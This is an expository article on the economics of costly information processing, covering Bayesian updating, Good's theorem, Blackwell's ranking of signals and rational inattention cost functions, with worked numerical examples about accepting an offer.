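# Paying to process a signal: full and partial processing in individual decisions and in games

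## Signals, beliefs and the value of information

Economic research on costly information processing is about people who must spend money, time or mental effort to learn from information they have already received. A shareholder who receives a long annual report, for example, learns nothing from it until she opens it, and she can read all of it, a few pages or nothing. Economists model this choice both for a person who decides alone and for a person in a game, where somebody wrote the document with its reader in mind or other people are studying the same facts. A reading cost that matters little to someone deciding alone can change the outcome of a game.

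Both kinds of model use the same vocabulary, much of it borrowed from statistics. The state is the fact the decider does not know. Her prior belief is the probabilities she gives to the possible states before she learns anything, and her posterior belief is the probabilities she gives them afterwards. A signal is the particular content that reaches her, such as a diploma or an advertisement. The signal structure is the rule that sets $\sigma(s \mid \theta)$, the probability of each signal $s$ in each state $\theta$. Terms vary by author. Liang (2022), in the graduate lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, calls the rule a signal, an experiment or an information structure, and its particular content a realization.

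### An offer and a report about it

A decider must accept or reject an offer that is good with probability 0.4. She gains 10 if she accepts a good offer, loses 10 if she accepts a bad one, and gets 0 if she rejects. With only her prior, her expected payoff from accepting is $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 10 = -2$, so she rejects.

Now give her a report with two items, A and B, each of which either passes or fails. A passes with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.8, independently of each other. The offer is good if both pass and bad otherwise, which agrees with the prior, since $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The report can therefore carry four different signals, and its signal structure looks like this:

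| State | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (prior 0.4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad (prior 0.6) | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The 2/3, for instance, is the probability that only B passes, $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, divided by the probability of a bad offer, 0.6.

Bayes' rule turns a prior and a signal into a posterior:

$$P(\theta \mid s) = \frac{\sigma(s \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \sigma(s \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')}$$

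The numerator is the probability that the state is $\theta$ and the signal is $s$, and the denominator is the total probability of the signal across all states. If someone reads the whole report, her belief that the offer is good goes to 1 if both items pass and to 0 if either fails. Suppose instead that a careless assistant reads it for her and answers only "yes" or "no", and that the answer is wrong one time in five whether or not the offer is good. She then hears "yes" with probability $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, which raises her belief to $0.32/0.44$, or about 0.73. A "no" lowers it to $0.08/0.56$, or about 0.14.

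The posterior depends on the prior as much as on the signal. Liang's example is a medical test that comes out positive for 95% of people with a condition and 5% of people without it, when one person in a hundred has the condition. A positive result is nineteen times as likely for someone who is ill, but there are ninety-nine healthy people for every ill one, so the posterior probability of illness after a positive result is only about 16%. Concluding that the patient is almost certainly ill is a tempting mistake, which psychologists and economists call base-rate neglect.

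Posteriors have one property that much of the later theory rests on: weighted by how often each signal arrives, they average to the prior.

$$\sum_s P(s)\, P(\theta \mid s) = p(\theta)$$

With the full report, the average belief after the signal is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.4$. With the careless assistant, it is $0.44 \times 0.73 + 0.56 \times 0.14$, which is again 0.4, apart from rounding. A person who expected the evidence to raise her belief on average should have raised it already. So a signal cannot raise her belief on average; it only spreads her belief to both sides of where it started.

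The converse is also true. Liang proves that for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal structure produces it. Suppose we want the decider to end up at 2/3 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4. These average to 0.4, the prior, so a suitable structure exists, and rearranging Bayes' rule gives it as $\sigma(s \mid \theta) = P(\theta \mid s)P(s)/p(\theta)$. The signal that leads to 2/3 must arrive with probability $(2/3 \times 0.6)/0.4 = 1$ when the offer is good and $(1/3 \times 0.6)/0.6 = 1/3$ when it is bad. This matches a lenient assistant who approves every good offer and one in three bad offers.

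### What a signal is worth

The value of information is the best expected payoff the decider can get with the signal, minus the best she can get without it, before any costs:

$$V = \sum_s P(s) \max_a E[u(a,\theta) \mid s] \; - \; \max_a E[u(a,\theta)]$$

Here $a$ is her action and $u(a,\theta)$ is her payoff from it. If she reads the whole report, she accepts when both items pass, which happens with probability 0.4 and brings 10, and she rejects otherwise. Her expected payoff is then 4, compared with 0 without the report, so a fully read report is worth 4. The careless assistant's answer is worth 2, because she accepts on a "yes" and her expected payoff is $0.32 \times 10 - 0.12 \times 10 = 2$. The lenient assistant's answer is also worth 2, since $0.4 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 2$.

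A signal can change beliefs and still be worth nothing, because its value depends on whether it could lead to a better action. When an assistant who errs two times in five says "yes", the decider's belief rises to exactly 0.5. Accepting then brings 0 on average, the same as rejecting, so the "yes" doesn't help her. In an example from Liang, a second signal is worthless. Someone must guess which of two equally likely states holds, and wins 1 for a correct guess. One clue that is right three times in four raises her chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4. A second, independent clue of the same kind either confirms the first, so she guesses as she would have anyway, or contradicts it, which returns her to even odds. Her chance of winning stays at 3/4.

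### Good's theorem

Under conditions that need some care, the value of information cannot be negative for a lone decider. The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard proof in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets it out step by step. The core of the proof is a single inequality. Write $f(a,s)$ for the probability of signal $s$ times the expected payoff of action $a$ given that signal. The informed decider picks the best action for each signal and gets $\sum_s \max_a f(a,s)$. The uninformed decider has to pick one action for all signals and gets $\max_a \sum_s f(a,s)$, which is never larger.

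Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares choosing without a signal to imposing one tax regime on a whole country. A government that does this cannot raise total income above what it would reach by giving each region the regime that suits it best. In the offer example, a decider who has read the report can still reject whatever it contains, so reading it does not lower her expected payoff. Torsell notes that a signal strictly raises expected payoff unless the same actions are best after every signal.

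These are expected values. In 12 cases out of 100, the careless assistant approves a bad offer, and the decider loses 10 that she would have kept if she had not asked.

Frank Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), two manuscript pages from the 1920s published decades after his death, contains an earlier version of Good's result. Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

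The proof is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise. One premise is that the information is free, which Ahmed and Salow explain as requiring no money, no time, and no giving up of anything else the decider could have been doing. Another is that looking does not change the state or the payoffs. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello must keep a match dry and, at the crucial moment, says he is sure it is dry because he lit it to check. In an example from the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader spoils a crime novel by learning the villain's name before choosing between it and a biography. In games this premise is often doubtful, because other people may change what they do once they expect the decider to be informed.

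The theorem also requires that the decider update by Bayes' rule, then choose the best action, and be sure in advance that she will do both. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has good reason not to look, because his captor is about to insert a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. Skyrms adds that the proof uses Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which the decider's own act is not evidence about the state. The theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, which allows the act to be evidence.

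The least obvious premise is that the decider can tell what she has learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in sixty directions. A glance rules out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. Someone offers a bet that the position is odd and another that it is even, each of which costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of the three are even, so the bet on even looks worth buying, but it loses. The same happens at every position, so she does better not to look, and she can work this out beforehand. This happens because she does not know which three positions her glance has left open. If she did, she would infer that the hand is at the middle one.

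Ahmed and Salow grant that it is disputed whether perception works this way. Standard economic models of blurred signals avoid the problem by assuming that the decider receives a definite signal, such as "yes" from a careless assistant, knows that she has received it, and knows how likely that signal is in each state. Good's theorem therefore covers blurred signals as well as sharp ones.

### Ranking signal structures

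Both assistants pass on a degraded version of the report, and the technical word for such a version is a garbling. One signal structure is a garbling of another if it can come from the other by blurring or merging the contents, without any further knowledge of the state. Formally, $\sigma'$ is a garbling of $\sigma$ if there are probabilities $\gamma(s' \mid s)$ such that

$$\sigma'(s' \mid \theta) = \sum_s \gamma(s' \mid s)\, \sigma(s \mid \theta)$$

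$\gamma$ does not depend on $\theta$, so each assistant needs only the report to answer. The careless assistant says "yes" with probability 0.8 if both items pass and 0.2 otherwise; the lenient one says "yes" with probability 1 if both pass and 1/3 otherwise.

Some garblings lose no information about the offer. If the three failing signals are merged into one, "not both", the decider can no longer tell which item failed, but her belief about the offer is still 0. Randomly splitting "not both" into three signals in the proportions 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 gives a four-signal structure exactly as informative about the offer as the original. In this sense the two versions are garblings of each other.

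David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a statistician can achieve with the first every pattern of expected losses achievable with the second. Blackwell took this definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved that an experiment is more informative than any garbling of it, but proved the converse only for two states. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gives a new proof, and removes the restriction to finitely many outcomes. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states the theorem in its modern form: every Bayesian decision maker does at least as well with structure $P$ as with structure $Q$, in every decision problem, if and only if $Q$ is a garbling of $P$.

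If $Q$ is a garbling of $P$, whoever holds $P$ can garble it herself and then do whatever the holder of $Q$ would have done, so she can never do worse. The converse is harder to prove. If $Q$ is not a garbling of $P$, some pattern of actions across states is achievable with $Q$ but not with $P$, and Liang's proof constructs payoffs that reward exactly that pattern. Good's theorem is a special case, since an empty signal is a garbling of every signal.

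Equivalently, the sharper structure replaces each posterior from the garbled one with a spread of posteriors that has the same average. After a "yes" from the lenient assistant, the decider's belief is 2/3. Had she read the report, her belief would have been 1 with probability 2/3 or 0 with probability 1/3, which averages to 2/3.

The ranking has a serious limitation, which is that it leaves most pairs of structures unranked. The two assistants show why. Each is worth 2 when accepting a bad offer costs 10. Change that loss, leave everything else alone, and they come apart:

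| Loss from accepting a bad offer | Full report | Careless assistant | Lenient assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |

(The first row subtracts the 1 that the decider would get by accepting without information when the loss is 5.) The full report is worth the most in every row, as the theorem requires. Which assistant is worth more depends on the loss from a bad offer, so neither assistant's word is a garbling of the other's. A theory that prices every signal structure therefore needs some measure of how much a person has learned, in addition to Blackwell's ranking.

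### Acquiring a signal and processing it

Good wrote his note to answer the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more of one's evidence is a better guide than one based on less. Ayer was asking about evidence a person already has, but Good's proof is about an observation she has yet to make. As Torsell recounts it, Good replied that the evidence in hand is a kind of record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. His theorem justifies making that observation "provided that the cost is negligible", a condition that theories of costly processing drop.

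The analysis here needs a distinction that Good did not need, between acquiring a signal and processing it. Acquiring a signal means getting access to it, and processing it means taking in its content so that one can act on it. Processing is full when the decider's action can depend on all of the signal's content. It is partial when her action can depend on only some of the content, as when she reads item A and skips item B, or can depend on the content only some of the time. Someone who acquires the report but never opens it is no better placed to decide on the offer than she was before.

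The same total cost can lead to different behaviour depending on how it is split between buying and reading. Suppose the report costs 3 to buy and 2 to read. The total of 5 is more than the 4 it is worth, so she does not buy it. If the report arrives unasked in the post, she reads it, because 2 is less than 4. She would also read it if she had bought it by mistake, since she cannot recover the 3.

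Accounting researchers, who study how investors use company filings, divide processing into more steps. Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic (2019), in *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors’ Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes*, distinguish awareness, acquisition and integration. Awareness is learning that a disclosure exists, for instance by watching the public database where American companies file their reports. Acquisition is obtaining the report and extracting the disclosure from it, which may be quick for a notice of an insider's share sale and slow for a detail buried in a footnote. Integration is working out what the disclosure means for the value of the firm, and an investor can keep doing this for as long as she likes, with further effort.

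Blankespoor and colleagues' terms do not quite match the distinction between access and reading. They call all three steps processing, and their acquisition step includes some reading, because the investor has to find the number on the page. They concede that "the lines between costs can be blurry". Blankespoor and deHaan (2025), in *Information processing costs*, still present the same three as the fundamental steps, each with its own costs.

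Jiang, in *Information processing cost and rational inattention*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, observes that the early literature usually did not distinguish the cost of processing information from the cost of acquiring it. In the best-known early model, by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, a trader pays a fixed sum to learn a private signal about a share's value. Jiang reads that sum as covering awareness, acquisition and integration. Later models let the trader pay more for a more precise signal, and there Jiang would count the fixed part of the cost as awareness and the variable part as acquisition and integration. Blankespoor and colleagues likewise find that many models have a single cost and do not specify whether it is for getting a disclosure or making sense of it.

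Merging the costs into one does no harm when the only question is whether the decider ends up informed and she faces every cost at once, since only the total then matters. The distinction between the costs does matter to a regulator who wants investors to be better informed. Blankespoor and colleagues point out that making filings easier to find lowers the costs of awareness and acquisition but does little to lower the cost of integration, so an investor who could not interpret the footnote before still cannot. The distinction can also matter to the theory. In the models they review, a higher acquisition cost makes share prices less informative, and so does a higher integration cost, but in a model with both costs the effect need not run in a single direction. According to Jiang, very few theoretical papers have yet explored what the separate costs imply.

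## What learning costs a person who decides alone

The simplest way to price learning is to put one price on a whole signal, which the decider pays if the information is worth more than that. The report on the offer is worth 4, so she gets it and reads it at any total cost below 4. *Rational Inattention Lecture 1* (Dean, 2022) gives a richer example. A firm must set a high, average or low price without knowing whether demand is good, medium or bad, to which it assigns probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Without more information, it does best with the average price and expects a profit of 1/2. Market research would give it one of two answers. The encouraging answer always comes when demand is good, half the time when demand is medium, and never when it is bad. After that answer, the firm sets the high price and expects a profit of 23/5. After the discouraging answer, it sets the low price and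 expects to lose 1/7, which is still better than it could do with the other prices. Its expected profit with the research is 11/6, which is 4/3 more than without it, so the research is worth buying at any price below 4/3.

How much the decider will pay for the report depends on her prior. If she thinks the offer is good with probability $p$, the report is worth $10p$ when $p$ is below one half, because without it she would reject the offer and miss the good ones. Above one half it is worth $10(1-p)$, because without it she would accept the bad offers too. If the report costs 3, she reads it when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7 and otherwise acts on her prior. Reading it moves her belief to 0 or 1, because this model doesn't let her buy only part of the report.

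Some models let the decider adjust one feature of the signal, such as the variance of a noisy measurement or the number of alternatives she looks at before she stops searching. Rational inattention models let her choose any signal structure, including ones nobody sells, and a cost function assigns a cost to each. She decides how much to learn and what to learn about by weighing the better choices she would make against the cost of attention.

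### Entropy and mutual information

The economist Christopher Sims introduced the theory in papers of 1998 and 2003 about the slow adjustment of prices and spending. He took his measure of learning from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon's entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_\theta p(\theta) \ln p(\theta)$$

It is zero for someone who is certain. With two states it peaks at $\ln 2$, about 0.693, when both are equally likely. The decider who gives the offer a 0.4 chance of being good has an entropy of 0.673, so she is nearly as uncertain as she could be. The mutual information between the state and the signal is the entropy of her prior minus the average entropy of her posteriors:

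$$I = H(p) - \sum_s P(s)\, H\big(P(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Reading the whole report removes all 0.673 of the uncertainty. The careless assistant's answer removes 0.186 on average, and the lenient assistant's removes 0.291. A garbled signal never has more mutual information than the original, so mutual information agrees with Blackwell's ranking. It also orders the pairs of signals that Blackwell's ranking leaves unordered.

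The standard cost function charges $\lambda I$, where $I$ is the amount of information processed and $\lambda$ is the price per unit. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, motivate it by imagining someone who learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each. By a theorem of Shannon's, the expected number of questions she needs is proportional to the fall in entropy. In Sims's 2003 model, the decider instead has a fixed capacity, so learning is free up to a limit and impossible beyond it. In a single problem the two models give the same kind of behaviour, with $\lambda$ corresponding to the value of a little more capacity. Their predictions differ when the stakes change, because a person who pays per unit can choose to process more information when more is at stake, while a person at full capacity cannot.

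### The choice rule

Choosing among all possible signal structures sounds hopeless as a mathematical problem. Matějka and McKay made it manageable in two steps.

They first show that the decider never wants two different signals that lead to the same action. If she did have two, she could merge them, take the same action as before and lose no payoff. Merging them would also reduce the information she pays for, because entropy is strictly concave. So each action she takes goes with exactly one posterior, and a signal amounts to a recommendation of an action. The problem now contains no signals at all. She simply chooses $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability of each action in each state. Write $P(a) = \sum_\theta p(\theta) P(a \mid \theta)$ for how often she takes action $a$ overall. Her objective is

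$$\sum_\theta p(\theta) \sum_a P(a \mid \theta)\, u(a,\theta) \;-\; \lambda \sum_\theta p(\theta) \sum_a P(a \mid \theta) \ln \frac{P(a \mid \theta)}{P(a)}$$

The second term is $\lambda$ times the mutual information between her action and the state.

The second step is ordinary calculus. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, which brings in a multiplier $\mu(\theta)$ for each state. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(a \mid \theta)$ to zero gives

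$$u(a,\theta) - \mu(\theta) + \lambda \big( \ln P(a) - \ln P(a \mid \theta) \big) = 0$$

so that $P(a \mid \theta) = P(a)\, e^{(u(a,\theta) - \mu(\theta))/\lambda}$. Requiring the probabilities to add up to one then eliminates $\mu(\theta)$:

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{P(a)\, e^{u(a,\theta)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\, e^{u(b,\theta)/\lambda}}$$

She is more likely to choose an action in states where its payoff is higher, and her choices follow payoffs more closely when $\lambda$ is lower. The weights $P(a)$ make her more likely to choose actions that looked good beforehand. If all the options look alike to her beforehand, the weights are equal and the rule becomes the multinomial logit, the formula economists most often use to describe choices among products or means of transport. The usual derivation of the logit assumes random tastes with a particular distribution, but here the randomness comes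 from mistakes that were not worth preventing.

The weights are not known in advance, since they are part of what she chooses. To find them, Matějka and McKay add the condition that the state-by-state probabilities must average to $P(a)$. For every action she ever takes, this means that

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\, \frac{e^{u(a,\theta)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\, e^{u(b,\theta)/\lambda}} = 1$$

### The offer at different prices

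With two states and two actions, anyone can solve the problem by hand. Bayes' rule turns the choice rule into a statement about beliefs. The belief that goes with action $a$ is $P(\theta \mid a) = p(\theta) P(a \mid \theta)/P(a)$, and when one divides the belief on accepting by the belief on rejecting, the prior and the denominator both cancel. Rejecting pays 0, so what remains is

$$\frac{P(\theta \mid \text{accept})}{P(\theta \mid \text{reject})} = e^{u(\text{accept},\theta)/\lambda}$$

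When $\lambda = 10$, the ratio is $e$ for a good offer and $1/e$ for a bad one. If $x$ is her belief that the offer is good when she rejects, her belief when she accepts is $ex$. Her beliefs that the offer is bad are then $1 - x$ and $1 - ex$, so $1 - ex = (1-x)/e$. This gives $x = 1/(1+e)$, about 0.27, and her belief when she accepts is about 0.73. The two beliefs have to average to the prior of 0.4, so she accepts with probability $(0.4 - 0.27)/(0.73 - 0.27)$, or about 28% of the time.

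The structure she designs is much blurrier than the report or either assistant's answer:

| What she learns from | Worth before costs | Entropy removed | Cost at λ = 10 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 4 | 0.673 | 6.73 | −2.73 |
| Lenient assistant | 2 | 0.291 | 2.91 | −0.91 |
| Careless assistant | 2 | 0.186 | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| Her own best structure | 1.31 | 0.091 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

The lenient assistant's answer is as valuable as the careless one's but costs more, because a "no" from the lenient assistant makes her certain that the offer is bad, and certainty is costly to reach. She would also reject the offer if she believed it had a 0.27 chance of being good. The cost depends on what she learns about the offer, not on how she learns it. A cost for processing the words of the report would require a different model.

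The price of information changes both her beliefs and her errors:

| λ | Belief when rejecting | Belief when accepting | Offers accepted | Good offers accepted | Bad offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 37% | 81% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 9% | 14% | 6% |

As the cost of learning, $\lambda$, rises, she misses more good offers. She accepts more bad offers at first and then fewer, because by $\lambda = 20$ she accepts hardly any offers. When she rejects an offer, she believes it is good with probability $1/(1+e^{10/\lambda})$. This reaches the prior of 0.4 when $e^{10/\lambda} = 1.5$, or $\lambda$ is about 24.7. Above that, she learns nothing and rejects every offer. Doubling both the gain and the loss has the same effect on her behaviour as halving $\lambda$.

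The prior cancelled out of the ratio that fixed the two beliefs. So if the prior moves to 0.5 while $\lambda$ stays at 10, she still rejects at 0.27 and accepts at 0.73, and only the frequencies change. She accepts half of all offers at a prior of 0.5 and 72% at a prior of 0.6. If the prior is below 0.27 or above 0.73, she learns nothing and simply rejects or accepts, respectively. With a ready-made signal, by contrast, the final belief depends on the prior. A "yes" from the careless assistant raises a prior of 0.4 to 0.73, but it raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.8. The designer's two beliefs stay the same because she adjusts the signal's structure to the prior, so that she accepts 73% of good offers at a prior of 0.5 and 52% at a prior of 0.4.

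### Options she ignores and options that wake her up

A rationally inattentive person designs her learning around the choice she faces, so the list of options affects what she learns. Matějka and McKay show this with a puzzle about the logit formula that Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. A traveller chooses a bus or a train with equal probability. If a second bus that differs only in colour is added, the plain logit formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the train's share falls from one half to one third. A rationally inattentive traveller who knows beforehand that the buses are equally good treats them as one option and takes the train as often as before. If instead she knows that exactly one of the buses is fast and that the train is of middling speed, she devotes all her attention to finding the fast bus and never takes the train.

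Adding an option can also make an old one more popular. In Dean's example, option $a$ pays 23 in either of two equally likely states, and option $b$ pays 20 in one and 25 in the other. A person gains so little from learning the state that it may not be worth the effort, and she takes $a$. If a new option $c$ pays 40 in the state where $b$ pays 20, and nothing in the other, learning the state becomes worthwhile. When she learns that $c$ would pay nothing, she picks $b$ for its 25. If she knew her payoffs but had randomly varying tastes, a new option could only take choices away from the old ones, so such a switch is evidence for costly attention over random taste.

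### Testing whether choices fit any cost at all

Entropy is one cost function among many. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2015), by Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, therefore tests whether behaviour is consistent with some cost of information, whatever its form. Dean's lecture explains the test with examples. A researcher shows a subject 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 are red with equal probability, and pays her according to her answer. The researcher knows the true state, the prior and the payoffs, and records how often the subject takes each action in each state, but does not see what she learned or what it cost her.

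The data must pass two checks. The first, which Caplin and Dean call "no improving action switches", requires each action to be the best one given what choosing it reveals about her beliefs. Suppose 49 and 51 red balls are equally likely, action $a$ pays 20 when 49 are red, and $b$ pays 10 when 51 are. She picks $b$ half the time when there are 49 and two thirds of the time when there are 51. When she picks $b$, the chance of 49 is therefore 3/7, and switching to $a$ would earn her 8.6 on average instead of 5.7. Because she could make this switch using only the information she already had, no cost of information can explain her choices.

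The other check, "no improving attention cycles", compares her choices across problems. Suppose she gets the answer right three quarters of the time for a prize of 10, and two thirds of the time for a prize of 20. Her expected winnings are 7.5 and 13.3, or 20.8 in total. If she had used the more accurate information structure for the larger prize and the less accurate one for the smaller, she would have expected to win 15 and 6.7, or 21.7 in total. The swap leaves her total information cost unchanged, whatever the cost function is, because she uses the same two structures. So no cost function can make her behaviour optimal. The general condition rules out gains from reassigning structures among any number of problems.

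Caplin and Dean proved that the two conditions are also sufficient. If the data pass both, there is a cost function under which everything the subject did was optimal, though there may be more than one. For example, if the numbers are reversed, so that she is right two thirds of the time for 10 and three quarters of the time for 20, the data pass. Her first choice implies that the sharper structure costs at least 0.83 more than the blurrier one, and her second implies that it costs at most 1.67 more. Any difference in that range fits the data. More problems narrow the range, but for a structure she never uses, the data give only a minimum cost.

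The information structure that researchers infer from her actions may be a garbling of what she learned, because some of what she learned may not show in her choices. According to Dean, any data that pass the test can also be explained by a cost function in which more informative structures never cost less and learning nothing costs nothing, so choices alone cannot refute those two assumptions. The theorem also assumes that the cost is subtracted from her payoff as a separate amount, which Dean notes is a real restriction. It allows extra information to add no cost, whereas Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, require more information to cost strictly more. They get the further condition that two different beliefs cannot share a best action, because she could have lowered her cost by not telling them apart.

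### Where entropy goes wrong

The entropy cost is a far more specific hypothesis than Caplin and Dean's. In the guessing problem it makes the odds of a right answer equal to $e^{v/\lambda}$ for a prize $v$, so doubling the prize squares the odds. A subject who is right two thirds of the time for a prize of 10 has odds of 2 to 1, so for 20 she should have odds of 4 to 1 and be right 80% of the time. The subject who was right 75% of the time passes the general test but fails this one. Caplin and Dean found in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (2013) that real subjects' accuracy also rises less with the prize than the formula predicts.

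A more basic complaint is that the entropy cost treats all states as equally easy to tell apart. States enter the choice rule only through payoffs. If a person receives a fixed prize for correctly saying whether more than 50 of 100 balls are red, the formula gives her the same chance of success with 51 red balls as with 99, and a sudden jump in her answers between 50 and 51. In a 2019 draft of *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy show that, within a broad family of cost functions, the entropy cost is the only one under which behaviour stays the same when states are merged or split without altering the pattern of payoffs. They see this as an ideal, in which a person wastes no attention on irrelevant detail. The ideal is least likely to hold where some distinctions are physically harder to see than others.

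### Posterior-separable costs

Posterior-separable costs keep the structure of the entropy cost but change the measure of uncertainty. The cost is the average rise in a strictly convex function of beliefs from the decider's prior to her posteriors. On a graph of the function with the belief on the horizontal axis, the cost is the vertical gap, at the prior, between the curve and the straight line joining its points at the two posteriors. If the function is minus entropy, this is Sims's cost. Other functions can make one state harder to learn about than another. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2022) classifies these costs by their consequences for behaviour. If the function is the same for every prior, the posteriors do not change when the prior moves between them, as in the example of the offer. Caplin and colleagues call this property "Locally Invariant Posteriors".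 Under a second property, "Only Payoffs Matter", the physical similarity of states has no effect on behaviour. Together, the two properties imply the entropy cost.

Nearly all work on rational inattention assumes posterior separability, often because it makes problems solvable. In *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, Denti (2022) gave conditions for testing the assumption on choice data. He applied them to experiments, found cases in which the assumption is not compelling, and proposed a generalization.

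### Constant marginal cost

Another objection comes from adding up signals. At $\lambda = 10$ and a prior of 0.4, one careless assistant's answer costs 1.86. A second answer, from an equally careless assistant who errs independently, adds only 1.23, and however many assistants she asks, the total can never pass 6.73, the cost of certainty. That is odd if each assistant charges a fee. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2022), in *The Cost of Information*, start from the opposite assumption. They require that two independent signals cost the sum of their separate costs, as when a firm surveys twenty customers for twice the price of ten, and that a signal which arrives only half the time costs half as much. With a continuity condition, and the requirement that equally informative structures cost the same, only one formula is left:

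$$C = \sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij} \sum_s \sigma(s \mid i) \ln \frac{\sigma(s \mid i)}{\sigma(s \mid j)}$$

The inner sum measures how strongly the signal favours state $i$ over state $j$, on average, when $i$ is true. For the careless assistant it is $0.6 \ln 4$, about 0.83, whichever state is true, and for two independent assistants it is exactly twice that. The coefficient $\beta_{ij}$ measures how hard it is to tell $i$ from $j$. For states that are quantities, such as a count of red balls or a party's share of the vote, Pomatto and colleagues argue for $\beta_{ij} = \kappa/(i-j)^2$, with $\kappa$ constant. Nearby states are then hard to tell apart, and the chance of a given answer rises with the state along a smooth S-shaped curve, as it does in experiments on perception.

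They acknowledge two drawbacks of this approach. A signal that rules out a state has infinite cost, so the full report on the offer and the lenient assistant's answer are both infeasible at any $\beta$. The number of coefficients also grows quickly with the number of states.

An earlier draft by Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz explains why both approaches can be reasonable. Sims's theory concerns the effort of reading a newspaper, while theirs concerns what the newspaper spends on gathering the news. In the terms used here, constant marginal cost suits acquiring a signal better than processing one. Reading a second article that largely repeats the first is less work, even if reporting it took just as long. So a theory of attention is not obviously defective because the second assistant's answer costs less than the first's.

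### Costs of experiments and costs of beliefs

The entropy cost also gives the same signal structure a different price for different people. At $\lambda = 10$, the careless assistant's answer costs 1.86 to someone whose prior is 0.4 and 0.08 to someone whose prior is 0.01, although the assistant does the same work for both. *Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2022) shows that such a cost cannot come from a price list that attaches a fixed price to each signal structure, which statisticians call an experiment. A fixed price does not change as the buyer becomes surer of the state, but the entropy cost falls to zero. A price list could reproduce this only if every experiment were free.

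Their remedy is to compute the entropy cost once, at a fixed reference prior such as even odds, and charge everyone that amount. This changes little for the offer at $\lambda = 10$. The decider accepts 27% of the time instead of 28%. Her posterior beliefs are about 0.28 and 0.74, and they now shift slightly when her prior changes. The 2021 version of *Experimental Cost of Information* acknowledges that the difference is negligible for a lone decider with a given prior. The difference becomes important in games, where the prior is a belief about what another player will do.

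Defenders of belief-based costs can point to models of learning in small steps. Someone who can stop and reconsider after each step will incur less cost if she starts out nearly sure, so the total cost of her learning ought to depend on her prior. Pomatto and colleagues cite work by Alexander Bloedel and Weijie Zhong showing that, under reasonable assumptions, a cost function cannot have constant marginal costs and also be independent of the prior when people can learn in sequence. Denti and colleagues accept that learning in sequence creates some dependence on the prior. But the derivations that arrive at the entropy cost let the cost of each small step vary freely with the learner's current belief, which is the point in dispute. Denti and colleagues show that if the cost of each experiment doesn't depend on the learner's belief, learning in steps still does not produce the entropy cost.

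### Recent work

By 2025 there were several alternatives to the entropy cost, but none gave a choice rule as simple as Matějka and McKay's. *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2025; latest version August 2026) aims for a similarly simple rule with a cost called f-information. This cost compares the distribution of signals in each state with a single reference distribution, chosen to be as close as possible to all of them. The further apart the states' distributions are, the higher the cost. Different measures of distance give different costs, including mutual information, all the posterior-separable costs and some others. The optimal choice rule is much like Matějka and McKay's. In each state, the probability of an action is a weight on that action multiplied by a function of its payoffs. In general the function can depend on the action's payoffs in every state,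 not only the true one. For mutual information, the function is the exponential of the payoff in the true state, and the weight is $P(a)$.

Two special cases address complaints about entropy. The first also uses only the payoff in the true state, but it lets the curvature of the function vary, much as economists vary a person's aversion to risk. The curvature controls how strongly accuracy responds to a larger prize, so this case can fit the subject who reached 75% when the entropy formula required 80%. Apart from mutual information itself, the costs in this case are not posterior-separable. The second, nested Shannon entropy, sorts states into groups of similar ones. The decider learns which group holds the true state and then which state in the group it is. Each step has its own cost, so telling similar states apart can be harder. The added realism makes testing harder, because a family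 broad enough to fit most behaviour rules out little of it. Bloedel and colleagues leave for later work the question of exactly which choices f-information rules out.

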